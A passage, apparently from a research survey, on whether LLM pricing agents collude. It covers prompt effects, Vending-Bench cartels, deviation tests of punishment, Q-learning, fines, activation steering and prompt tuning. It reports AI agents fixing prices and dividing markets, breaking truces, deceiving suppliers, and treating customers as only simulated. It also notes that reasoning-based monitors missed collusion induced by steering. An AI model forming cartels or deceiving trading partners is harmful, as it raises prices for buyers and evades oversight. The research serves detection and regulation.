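| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The content of the plans must have affected prices. Deleting the other notes could also have had an effect, but the researchers deleted them in both versions and prices moved in opposite directions. Each plan also had more effect on agents that were less inclined to act that way without it. An agent with the profitability prompt seems to avoid price wars without being told to, so a plan that reminds it to do so adds little.

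Worry about price wars explains only part of the higher prices. The average increase of 0.039 is about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, and it applies to a single decision early in the game. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The plans also differed more broadly between prompts, with those written under the sales prompt dealing more with undercutting and exploring, and those written under the profitability prompt dealing more with maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor.

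The game has the same equilibria under both prompts, and telling the agents to maximise long-run profit does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Undercutting the monopoly price raises an agent's profit immediately, but the effect on its long-run profit depends on how the rival will react, which the agent has to guess. The closing words of the prompt influence that guess, or at least how much attention the agent gives it.

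A merchant could easily choose the profitability prompt without intending to collude, and asking the model would not reveal the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the prompt would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

### Dividing a market instead of raising a price

Sellers of several goods can also avoid competing by leaving some goods to each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues tested Cournot agents that decided how to divide their resources among several goods. Without any instruction to collude, the agents came to dominate different ones.

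A simple version of the game shows why firms can earn more by dividing the markets between them. Two firms can each make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 15 minus the total quantity of that good sold. If they compete in both markets, each firm makes 5 units of each good, so both prices are 5 and each firm earns 25 per good, or 50 in total. If each firm takes one good for itself, it makes 7.5 units and earns 56.25 by selling them at 7.5 each, 50% more than the price when they compete.

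Dividing the market this way is not an equilibrium if the firms play only once. Either firm could enter the other's market with 3.75 units and earn another 14.06, so staying out requires some restraint or fear of retaliation. Firms may also divide a market without colluding, since specialising may be efficient even under competition if each firm is much better at making one of the goods. Market division is therefore stronger evidence of collusion when the agents' costs are similar.

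### Sellers that can talk to each other

In August 2026, Anthropic compared markets with and without a private channel through which agents could talk. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price of 10. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on which niches each seller would cover. The agreement combined price fixing with market division.

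When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also describes this as collusion, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers with identical costs might also charge identical prices under full competition, so the price level matters more than the match. Anthropic does not report the price level or the number of runs.

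Matching a competitor's price can raise prices. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. The agent matched the rule's price from the third period onward, so both kept selling, and their prices rose together to the price ceiling by period 21.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has reported cartels in a more realistic setting. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machines at the same location, buy stock from suppliers and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

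Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five arena runs with three models. Only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels.

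Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to make a deal. But even per email, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", so ignorance of the rules does not explain this behaviour. It also sometimes reasoned that the customers were only part of a simulation. A model that reasons this way may behave differently with real customers, so the cartel rates are an uncertain guide to real markets.

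An agreement does not guarantee a high price, because its members can cheat. In a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. By giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin, Sol could win customers from rivals that kept their word. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this defection. Opus 5 also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, then broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

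High prices in these simulations can also be mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists overpricing in the arena as one reason for the model's poor results. Fable 5 proposed cartels but still finished behind both of its competitors.

Newer models do not always collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three models colluded in four arena games. This is probably not because they are more honest in general, since all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to rule out occasional cartels.

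### When prices stay competitive

The fullest evidence on what keeps prices low comes from Bichler and colleagues, published in October 2026. Competition in their market is harsher than in the standard pricing game. Two firms sell identical goods that cost them 0.10 a unit, and the firm with the lower price sells all 1,000 units that buyers want. If the prices are equal, each firm sells 500. Buyers will pay at most 0.36 a unit.

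The firms choose from 21 possible prices, spaced 0.013 apart. If both charge k steps above cost, each earns 500 × 0.013k. A firm that undercuts by one step sells twice as much at a margin of k − 1 steps, so it earns 1,000 × 0.013(k − 1). Undercutting is more profitable when 2(k − 1) > k, or k > 2. The competitive prices, meaning the equilibria of a single round, are therefore the three lowest: 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

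Agents built like those of Fish and colleagues kept their prices well above this range, even though any one of them could have won the whole market by cutting its price slightly. They left buyers with 15% of the surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what the goods cost. Other agents used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but worked from summaries of their own results and set a distribution over prices for 25 or 50 periods. These agents left buyers with 95% of the surplus.

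To find out which of these differences mattered, the researchers returned to the standard pricing game, changed one feature at a time, and ran each version five times. The collusion index in the table is based on prices.

| Change to the agent | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Chooses from 21 fixed prices, or sets a distribution over them | About 1 |
| Cannot see the rival's price, or sees a summary instead of the raw record | About half as high |
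| Cannot see the rival's price and sees only a summary | Lower still |
| All of these, with a new decision only every 50 periods | 0.13 |

Changing the information given to the agent therefore had far more effect than changing the form of its answer. Shortening the raw record did not lower prices. Results varied widely between runs when the researchers changed the information, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but the overall difference between the two kinds of change is large.

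The agents' notes suggest that agents keep prices high when they consider how a rival would react to a cut, since an agent that ignores this reaction has no reason to forgo a profitable cut. Agents given the raw record and visible rival prices discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war or restore a high price. Agents given summaries and no rival prices did so in only 3% to 6%. They wrote about which of their own prices had sold well, and their search led them to lower prices.

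A prompt that produces near-monopoly prices with one set of records may be harmless with another. The agents that reconsidered their prices every 50 periods had the same kind of profit-oriented prompt as those that kept prices high, yet they ended near the competitive price. Hiding rival prices does not always help either, because an agent can learn from its own sales that high prices are profitable if a differently built competitor keeps its price high.

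Economists usually expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, since each seller gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit and gains more by undercutting the others. Bichler and colleagues tested the raw-record agents in two larger markets, running each market once. With three sellers, the price repeatedly fell towards the competitive range and recovered, averaging 0.26 over the last 100 periods. With four, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from period 74 every seller charged the maximum of 0.36.

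Each of the four then earned 65 per period. A seller that charged slightly less would have taken the whole market and earned almost 260 in that period. Bichler and colleagues call such patterns "price regimes" instead of equilibria because they did not test whether a seller could have earned more by departing from the pattern once its rivals had reacted.

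## Testing whether high prices are held up by the threat of punishment

In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, four sellers all charged the maximum price. They may have been enforcing that price through the threat of punishment, or each may have been missing a chance to profit by undercutting the others. We can't tell which without knowing how the others would have reacted to a price cut.

An agent may charge a high price for reasons other than the threat of retaliation. It may add the same markup to its costs whatever its rivals do. It may anchor on the numbers in its prompt, so that its behaviour depends on whether prices are in dollars or cents. Or its past experience may have misled it about how much a lower price would earn. An authority can try to make a cartel unprofitable, but a fine may not affect an agent that prices high for one of these other reasons. That agent may need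 a different prompt or different training.

### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test for enforcement directly by copying a running market, including every agent's records and notes, and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Both versions then continue, and the difference between them shows how the rival reacts to the cut.

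Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs would normally diverge even without a forced cut. To prevent this, Tran and Yu give both runs the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. In a trial without a forced cut, the rivals in the two runs made identical choices in 94% to 98% of calls to a model on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23% to 45% of calls to a model through OpenAI's service, which follows seeds less reliably. Results for OpenAI's models are therefore noisier.

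Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the standard pricing game, and the test forces one of them to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, in a copy of the game. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1 for each unit of the forced cut.

A rival that responds to a price cut with a smaller cut of its own may not be punishing it. When one firm cuts its price, the other loses customers, and the price that maximises its own current profit falls. Tran and Yu calculate that a rival interested only in current profit would lower its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They count a response as punishment only if it exceeds this baseline. At a price of 1.81 the baseline is 0.43, so such a rival would still lower its price by about 0.08.

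The demand formula gives the value of the cut to the firm that makes it, assuming that firm returns to 1.81 after one period and δ is 0.95.

| Rival's next price | Gain during the cut | Loss in the next period | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1.73 (maximises current profit) | 3.9 | 4.2 | about 0 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 3.9 | 9.8 | −5.4 |

The price cut roughly breaks even against a rival that isn't punishing it, so at these prices the cut's profitability is a poor test for punishment. The size of the rival's response is more informative.

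Tran and Yu also test placebo agents, which have no reason to collude because only the current period counts for them. If a placebo agent sets the same prices or reacts in the same way as an ordinary agent, those prices or reactions are not evidence of collusion.

Another check multiplies every cost, price and profit by ten, as if the currency had changed. Every equilibrium keeps the same collusion index, but a fixed markup does not. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original game, for an index of 0.06. When the cost is 10, it charges 10.50, and the index becomes

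(10.50 − 14.73)/(19.25 − 14.73) = −0.94.

Finally, the researchers checked that the test detects agents known to punish price cuts. They told agents running Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with the competitive price. These agents responded by 1.72 per unit, and Q-learning programs trained as in Calvano et al. responded by 1.30. Cutting the price lost money in both cases.

### Models that only have a prompt

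Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Some of the others would have looked collusive if judged only by their prices.

| Model | Collusion index | Index with prices ×10 | Response per unit of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Phi-4 and Mistral-7B barely reacted to a price cut. Qwen3-32B reacted more than the baseline, but its response in the placebo test, 0.48, was also above the baseline. Changing the currency moved all three models far from their original index, so their high prices came at least partly from the numbers they saw.

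A similar problem arose in a trading game in which two traders privately learn what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price against them, so a cartel would place smaller orders. Four times as much background trading makes the best order four times as large, but models without reasoning hardly changed their orders. Two Qwen3-8B traders had an index of −5.10 in the quieter market and 1.37 in the busier one. Taken at face value, these values would suggest extreme competition in the first market and a cartel in the second. In the 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, no trader punished a forced deviation unless its instructions told it to.

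GPT-5.2, by contrast, responded to a 10% cut by 1.01 per unit when using the prompt and notes that Fish and colleagues designed, compared with 0.37 for the baseline and 0.45 for its placebo. But only two of its eight runs settled at cartel-like prices. In another, both firms charged so far above the monopoly price that they earned only 61% of the competitive profit.

One of the cartel-like runs settled at a price of 1.81, which an agent's notes described as a stable equilibrium worth preserving. Tran and Yu rebuilt the final state of that market with the same history and notes, then used one sentence in the prompt to change the agents' goal to current profit alone. The rival's response to a forced price cut fell from a full match to 0.40 per unit of the cut, about what the baseline predicts. The rival still read a plan to punish price cuts by matching them, but no longer followed it. The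 comparison used only four forced cuts in one run, which the researchers had picked for its high price, so the result might differ in other runs.

### Training partners as incentives

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that choices followed by higher rewards become more likely. Tran and Yu used it to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to set prices. The reward for each price included current and later profits, with each period's profit counting 0.9 times as much as the previous period's. They changed only the rival and kept the market and profit formula the same. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself.

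| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Price against its copy | Response per unit of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add 0.50 to the cost | 1.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, which repeats the agent's last price | Keep the price high | 2.00 | 0 |
| A cheater, which often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | 2.00 in seven of nine runs | 1 in those seven |

In self-play, the copies did not systematically undercut each other, so the agent had nothing to gain from watching its rival. Against tit-for-tat, a price cut won customers for one period, but tit-for-tat matched it in the next, so keeping the price high was more profitable. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, however, so the agent got no practice in responding to a cut. It learned to avoid punishment but not to inflict it. When two copies met, each could have gained 39% of a period's competitive profit from a 10% cut, because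 the other would not have reacted.

The cheater charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. Matching the cut pays almost immediately because the cheater goes back to the monopoly price whatever the agent does. When two copies of the trained agent played each other, the habit of matching cuts could also deter undercutting. A 10% cut lost money in four of the nine runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three others, the copies held a high price but a 10% cut was profitable. In the remaining two, they drove each other's prices down to cost or below, at least in many sessions.

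Even the four successful pairs were not at an equilibrium. They charged 2.00, which is above the monopoly price, so a price cut of up to 5% could raise profit even though the rival matched it. The agents' learned behavior also depended partly on the specific numbers used in training. When prices were ten times as large, two of the seven high-price pairs set prices well below the competitive level.

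Price records alone could not show which agents punish, since both kinds of pair charged 2.00 almost all the time. The deviation test could identify them even in a mixed market. An agent trained against the cheater matched its rival's price cut, while one trained against tit-for-tat ignored it.

A training partner is therefore itself an incentive, because it determines which prices are profitable even when the profit formula is unchanged. But it can only teach an agent actions that the agent sometimes tries. The cheater would have stopped undercutting for ten periods if the agent had responded with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own. Responding this way every time would have earned the agent about 5% more than the best alternative. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and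 never adopted it.

Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. Tran and Yu then forced the small model to start a war in one in ten of its answers to the cheater and trained it on the results. It learned to start wars by itself, but in three of four runs it mostly did so only in situations like those where it had been forced to.

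Rivals can also teach agents to compete. In three runs, Tran and Yu trained an agent against rivals that cheated in 80% of periods. The agent gave up the high price and settled near the competitive price, both during training and against a copy of itself. Agents trained only for current profit did the same against every type of rival. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might produce different strategies.

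### The dispute over Q-learning

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that Q-learning programs keep prices high by threatening to punish price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same pricing game and reproduced both the high prices, with an average collusion index of 0.67, and the temporary drop in prices after a forced one-period cut. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

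The researchers then stopped all learning and examined the programs' complete strategies. With learning stopped, each of the 225 possible combinations of previous prices led to exactly one next combination. In 89% of pairs, all 225 eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices. These pairs would therefore return to their usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated. When one program was forced to raise its price, its rival cut its own from an average of 1.78 to 1.51. Tran and Yu found the same reaction in their own Q-learning programs. Responding to a price increase with a cut can be part of an equilibrium, but it also punishes a firm for raising its price towards the cartel level.

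The strongest evidence that the threat of punishment does not hold up high prices is that a firm could have profited by cheating in a better way than the standard test allows. That test makes a firm cut its price once and then return to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed strategy, letting the firm depart from its old strategy repeatedly. This plan increased discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and by 10.4% in five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule. High prices survived because neither program had found the profitable plan.

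The programs' behaviour with other opponents also suggests that they had not learned a general strategy for cooperation. When the researchers paired programs from separate runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. They also tested the programs against a rival that cooperated until the first price cut and then punished forever, and 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.

The two audits agree on how Q-learning programs react to a brief price cut, but they use different standards for enforcement. Tran and Yu test whether a particular cut leads to a strong enough response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply the stricter standard of a Nash equilibrium, looking for any plan that would raise profit. Passing Tran and Yu's test therefore does not prove that a high price is an equilibrium. The stricter test is hard to apply to an LLM agent because, unlike a Q-learning program, it has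 no table that lists its complete strategy.

Q-learning programs can also avoid competing because of a learning error. In Tran and Yu's trading game, they ended up 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, even though rivals never reacted to cheating and cheating was profitable. Random price movements had made some large orders look unprofitable, so the programs stopped trying them. The effect disappeared when the programs updated the value of every possible order after each period, including those they had not placed.

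These findings do not extend to every learning program. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a newer method that uses neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices. The method could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of cases, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. In the others, the gain from such a deviation was typically only hundredths of a percent. A deviation planned over several periods might still gain more, as it did with Q-learning.

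### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can be high without threats and without any seller failing to maximise profit, contrary to what economists have often assumed. In the paper's model, one seller uses a no-regret learning program, which over time earns at least about as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller ignores past prices and draws each new price from a fixed distribution.

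A simple case shows how this can raise prices. Two sellers have no costs, and one buyer will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. The seller with the fixed distribution chooses it so that its price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. It charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability of 0.37. If the learning program charges p, its expected profit is

p × 0.37/p = 0.37.

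Every price in this range gives the learning program the same profit, so a slight change to the distribution can make a price just below 1 the best choice, and the program then settles there. The other seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74, although full competition would push the price close to zero. This agrees with numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that prices of at least 2/e (about 0.74) of the monopoly price are possible.

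Neither seller has a rule for punishing the other. But the seller with the fixed distribution cannot take the whole market for long by always undercutting, because the learning program would learn to lower its price too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the two sellers' choices of program can form a Nash equilibrium if the learning program meets a stronger condition, no-swap-regret. If both programs meet that condition, prices become competitive, so a regulator would have to check both sellers.

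Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains why such cases are difficult for regulators, who have traditionally looked for explicit collusion. A ban on programmed retaliation would not prevent them either. A one-period deviation test would probably miss them too, because the seller with the fixed distribution cannot react, and one unusual price may barely affect a program that learns from a long history. However, these results depend on the programs' mathematical guarantees, which LLM agents lack.

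### What this means for the GPT-4 experiment

Fish and colleagues suggest that their GPT-4 agents kept prices high because they expected retaliation, and that the agents also retaliated when a rival charged less. The evidence that they expected retaliation is stronger than the evidence that they retaliated. The implanted notes show that concern about price wars raises prices. But the agents trained against tit-for-tat also avoided cutting their prices, even when playing against copies that would never have responded, so expecting retaliation can deter an agent even when there is no real threat of it.

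The regression is weaker evidence of retaliation because firms that only maximise current profit also lower their prices when a rival does. Tran and Yu ran the same analysis on a gpt-oss-20b agent that had been told to ignore future profits. The estimated effect of the rival's last price was 0.21, about twice the estimate for GPT-4. The regression can also miss enforcement, because it can't estimate how firms respond to price changes if neither firm ever changes its price.

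Writing about price wars also does not show that a model will punish price cuts. Several of the models Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Lee and Park (2026) likewise found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that models' written reasoning was an unreliable guide to collusive behaviour. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so its agents may have punished price cuts. Their GPT-5.2 results make Fish and colleagues' explanation plausible for some runs with that newer model, but cannot confirm it for the original experiment.

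### How the cause changes the effect of a fine

An authority can base a fine on the price level without knowing why the price is high. In Garra's simulations, for example, the penalty took a larger share of profit when prices stayed above the competitive level and a smaller share as they fell. But whether such a fine changes the price depends on why the price is high.

If retaliation sustains the monopoly price, the fine has to make the cartel less attractive than cheating. Suppose each firm pays F in every period in which both charge the monopoly price, and a firm that undercuts escapes the fine. The minimum δ under permanent retaliation rises from 0.39 to

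(41.2 − (33.7 − F))/(41.2 − 22.3) = (7.5 + F)/18.9.

For firms with a δ of 0.95, the fine F would have to exceed about 10.5, or 92% of each firm's extra profit from the cartel. A smaller fine might have no effect. The authority could instead make price cuts harder to see, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that agents cannot credibly threaten to punish cheating they cannot reliably detect.

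If an agent wrongly expects retaliation, cutting its price would already be profitable, but the agent does not know this. A fine on high prices may need to be large enough to outweigh the losses the agent expects from a price war. Evidence that the rival ignores price cuts could lead the agent to lower its price without any fine. If high prices do not depend on threats, a fine on retaliation would have no effect, but a fine on high prices could lower them if the learning program counted the fine as lost profit.

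An agent with a fixed markup would not respond to a fine unless someone changed its instructions or retrained it with the fine included in its profits. A charge on each unit sold could even backfire, because an agent that treated the charge as part of its cost would add its usual markup and pass the whole charge on to buyers.

When high prices result from learning errors, the effect of a fine depends on whether the agent is still learning. A fine can deter a Q-learning program that is still learning, because it lowers the program's estimate of the value of the price that caused it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's claim that "only an agent that carries a rule can be deterred" is therefore too strong for such programs. A program with a fixed strategy would keep charging the same price despite the fine. Breaking up the pair of programs could lower prices in that case, although programs that resume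 learning can return to higher prices after tens of thousands of periods.

If an agent anchors on numbers, the wording of a fine may matter more than its size. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3-0.6B agent, which opened at that price in 51% of sessions. Of 19 trained versions, 16 did so at least 97% of the time. When they changed the number to 1.70 for one of these trained agents, it always opened at 1.70. A warning that fines start at 1.70 could therefore lead such an agent to charge 1.70, even if it would otherwise charge less.

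## Changing what agents are told and how they are trained

The main alternative to changing an agent's payoffs, as a fine does, is to change its goal. A firm can do this by rewriting the prompt. Fish and colleagues showed with two prompts that a few words can change prices substantially. Someone with access to the model itself can also train it further or alter its internal calculations while it runs.

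### Telling agents not to collude

The most obvious instruction is to tell agents not to collude, which Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. They asked two agents in the standard pricing game to maximise long-run profit, then added that the agents must "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion". Most of their experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They ran each prompt 20 times, for 300 periods each time. They began every price record with a round in which both prices were within 0.05 of the competitive price, to see whether agents would move away from competition.

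They later gave some of the same prompts to GPT-5.4. The index in this table is based on profits.

| Instruction | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.44 | 1.554 | 0.20 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.782 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 | 1.474 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.01 | 1.474 | 0.00 |

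The instruction to avoid collusion raised the small model's average price by 14%, almost to the monopoly level of 1.925, but the firms earned less. Their profit of 24.4 each was not statistically distinguishable from the competitive level, so they were not running a successful cartel. Two firms that both charged 1.90 in every period would have earned 33.7 each, so these firms' prices must have varied widely.

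The small model was bad at following other instructions too. When the researchers told it to maximise demand, it sold 35.9 units per period, fewer than the 43.5 it sold when told to maximise profit. When they replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, it charged 2.829, just below the ceiling of 2.89 in its prompt. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the model is reluctant to do anything that interferes with profit. That does not explain the demand result, since the model also earned less than it did under the ordinary profit prompt, so limited ability seems a better explanation.

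With GPT-5.4, the same sentence brought the price down to the competitive level. The paper's claim that agents collude even when people tell them not to therefore depends on the small model's results. But the GPT-5.4 result also has a weakness, because the record opened near the competitive price and an agent could obey by leaving its price roughly where it started. Starting the agents at a high price would be a harder test, and closer to the situation of a firm whose prices have already risen.

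### Steering the model from inside

Riemer and colleagues had more success with the small model when they changed its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. To find examples of reasoning that led to high or low profits, they first simulated ten continuations from every period of ten finished games and estimated how the decisions in each period affected later profits. They then selected 50 periods that pushed the market towards collusion and 50 that pushed it towards competition.

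The steering vector v is the model's average activation while reasoning in the first group minus its average in the second, scaled to a length of 1. As the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h at layer 18 of its 28 layers:

h′ = h + m·v.

A positive m should push the agent towards collusion and a negative m towards competition. The researchers also had an unsteered copy of the model read the agents' reasoning and estimate the probability that they were colluding.

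| m | Price | Profit index | Estimated probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.01 | 32.4% |
| −15 | 1.529 | 0.16 | 32.8% |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.44 | 34.3% |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.63 | 32.4% |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.78 | 33.7% |

Steering moved the agents from near-perfect competition to 78% of the cartel's extra profit, but the estimate based on their reasoning hardly changed. Seven judge models also failed to detect the shift. When the prompt told the agents to collude, however, the same small judge's average score for likely collusion rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. An inspector who reads the reasoning might therefore catch a cartel requested in the prompt but miss one built into the model.

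The method also worked with three agents, although steering only one of the three had no clear effect. With m = −50, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all had profit indices close to zero. One of them still charged 1.57, so low profits do not guarantee competitive prices. When all costs and prices were about ten times as large, steering still affected profits, but its effect on prices was no longer statistically clear.

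These are preliminary results from small and medium-sized open models. The method needs access to a model's internals, which a merchant using a closed model through an online service does not have.

### Tuning prompts for profit

Firms that use pricing agents will probably adjust their prompts and keep the versions that earn the most. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, automated this process. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the same prompt competed in four markets for 30 periods each. Another language model then read the records and rewrote the strategic advice in the shared prompt to increase profits. Tian limited this model to general advice, with no specific prices, and forbade it to pass secret information through the prompt. The cycle ran three times.

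The agents already charged more than the competitive price before tuning. Tuning did not significantly change their total profit, but it made prices steadier and moved each agent's profit closer to the monopoly level. The agents behaved similarly in new markets with different demand.

When two firms earn unequal profits, each can move closer to the monopoly profit without changing their total profit. In the standard pricing game, a firm charging 1.66 against a rival charging 1.925 earns 41.2, and the rival earns about 20. On average, these profits are 10.6 away from the monopoly profit of 33.7. If the firms split the same total equally, each earns about 30.6, which is about 3 away. An equal split gives neither firm an obvious grievance, which may make high prices easier to maintain. The statistical evidence for the improvement is modest, with a p-value of 0.03 for one of several comparisons.

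The tuned prompts read like ordinary business advice. The first revision included an instruction to think about price relative to the competitor's. The second added one to "ratchet" upward when competitors' prices rose, keeping a stable discount or premium. The third added advice to avoid ties and to stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results. Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination. The advice to follow price increases best supports that interpretation, but the advice to offer a discount could equally describe normal competition. Tian did not force price cuts to test whether the agents would punish them.

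A manager who approved such a prompt might see nothing wrong with it. But Tian's optimiser was set up to increase the two agents' combined profit, and it gave both the same advice, so it was more like a software vendor tuning one pricing tool for competing clients than a firm tuning its own agent.

The GPT-5.4 prices show why this difference matters. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to keep the instruction to avoid collusion, which lowers its price from 1.554 to 1.474. The demand formula gives these profits when prices are steady:

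| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.554 | 1.554 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 1.474 | 1.554 | 25.6 | 21.8 |
| 1.474 | 1.474 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

If only one firm adopts the instruction, it loses nothing at first, because the extra sales make up for the lower price. The rival loses 15% and has a reason to cut its own price. Once it does, the first firm is 13% worse off than at the start. The instruction would therefore look harmless in a short trial, but harmful to the firm in a trial long enough to include the rival's reaction. A vendor tuning both agents together would see the full loss immediately. In either of the last two cases, repeated tuning could remove the instruction without anyone deciding to collude.

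### Training on self-interest or on a moral rule

Further training can change an agent's goal in a way that depends less on the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on small sets of artificial examples from simple games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. For each game, they calculated the best choice for a particular kind of player and trained the model to make it.

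One version of GPT-4o learned to choose like a player who cares only about its own payoff. The other learned to choose like a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Kant's ethics. Both versions and the original model then set prices in a repeated game with two sellers, under prompts that implicitly encouraged collusion or emphasised competition.

| Agent | Prices when the prompt encouraged collusion | Prices when the prompt emphasised competition |
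|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral | Above the competitive price, but the lowest of the three | Well below the competitive price |

Training a model to be selfish lowered its prices because the training games end after a move or two. Such short games reward taking an immediate gain, which in a pricing game comes from undercutting rivals. Tran and Yu's agents also learned to compete when their training rewarded only current profit.

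The moral agent's low prices are harder to explain. A simple formula for its kind of preference is

V = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x),

where x is the agent's own action, y is the other player's, π is the agent's payoff and κ is the weight on the moral question. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such an agent cooperates with a cooperator if 3 ≥ 5(1 − κ) + κ, so κ must be at least 0.5. For two sellers, π(x, x) is the profit each would earn if both charged the same price, and it is highest at the monopoly price. Increasing κ from 0 to 1 should therefore raise the price from 1.473 to 1.925.

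The moral agent moved in the opposite direction. It may have learned a broader idea of fairness that includes buyers, or a general reluctance to take advantage of others. The moral principle used to generate the training examples did not predict the agent's prices, so a regulator would need to test a trained agent in a market before relying on it.

The moral agent's prices also differed the least between the two kinds of instruction. This would be useful to a regulator, since a merchant could not so easily undo the training by changing the prompt. However, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4o, and newer models may learn something different from the same examples.

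### When the model matters more than the instructions

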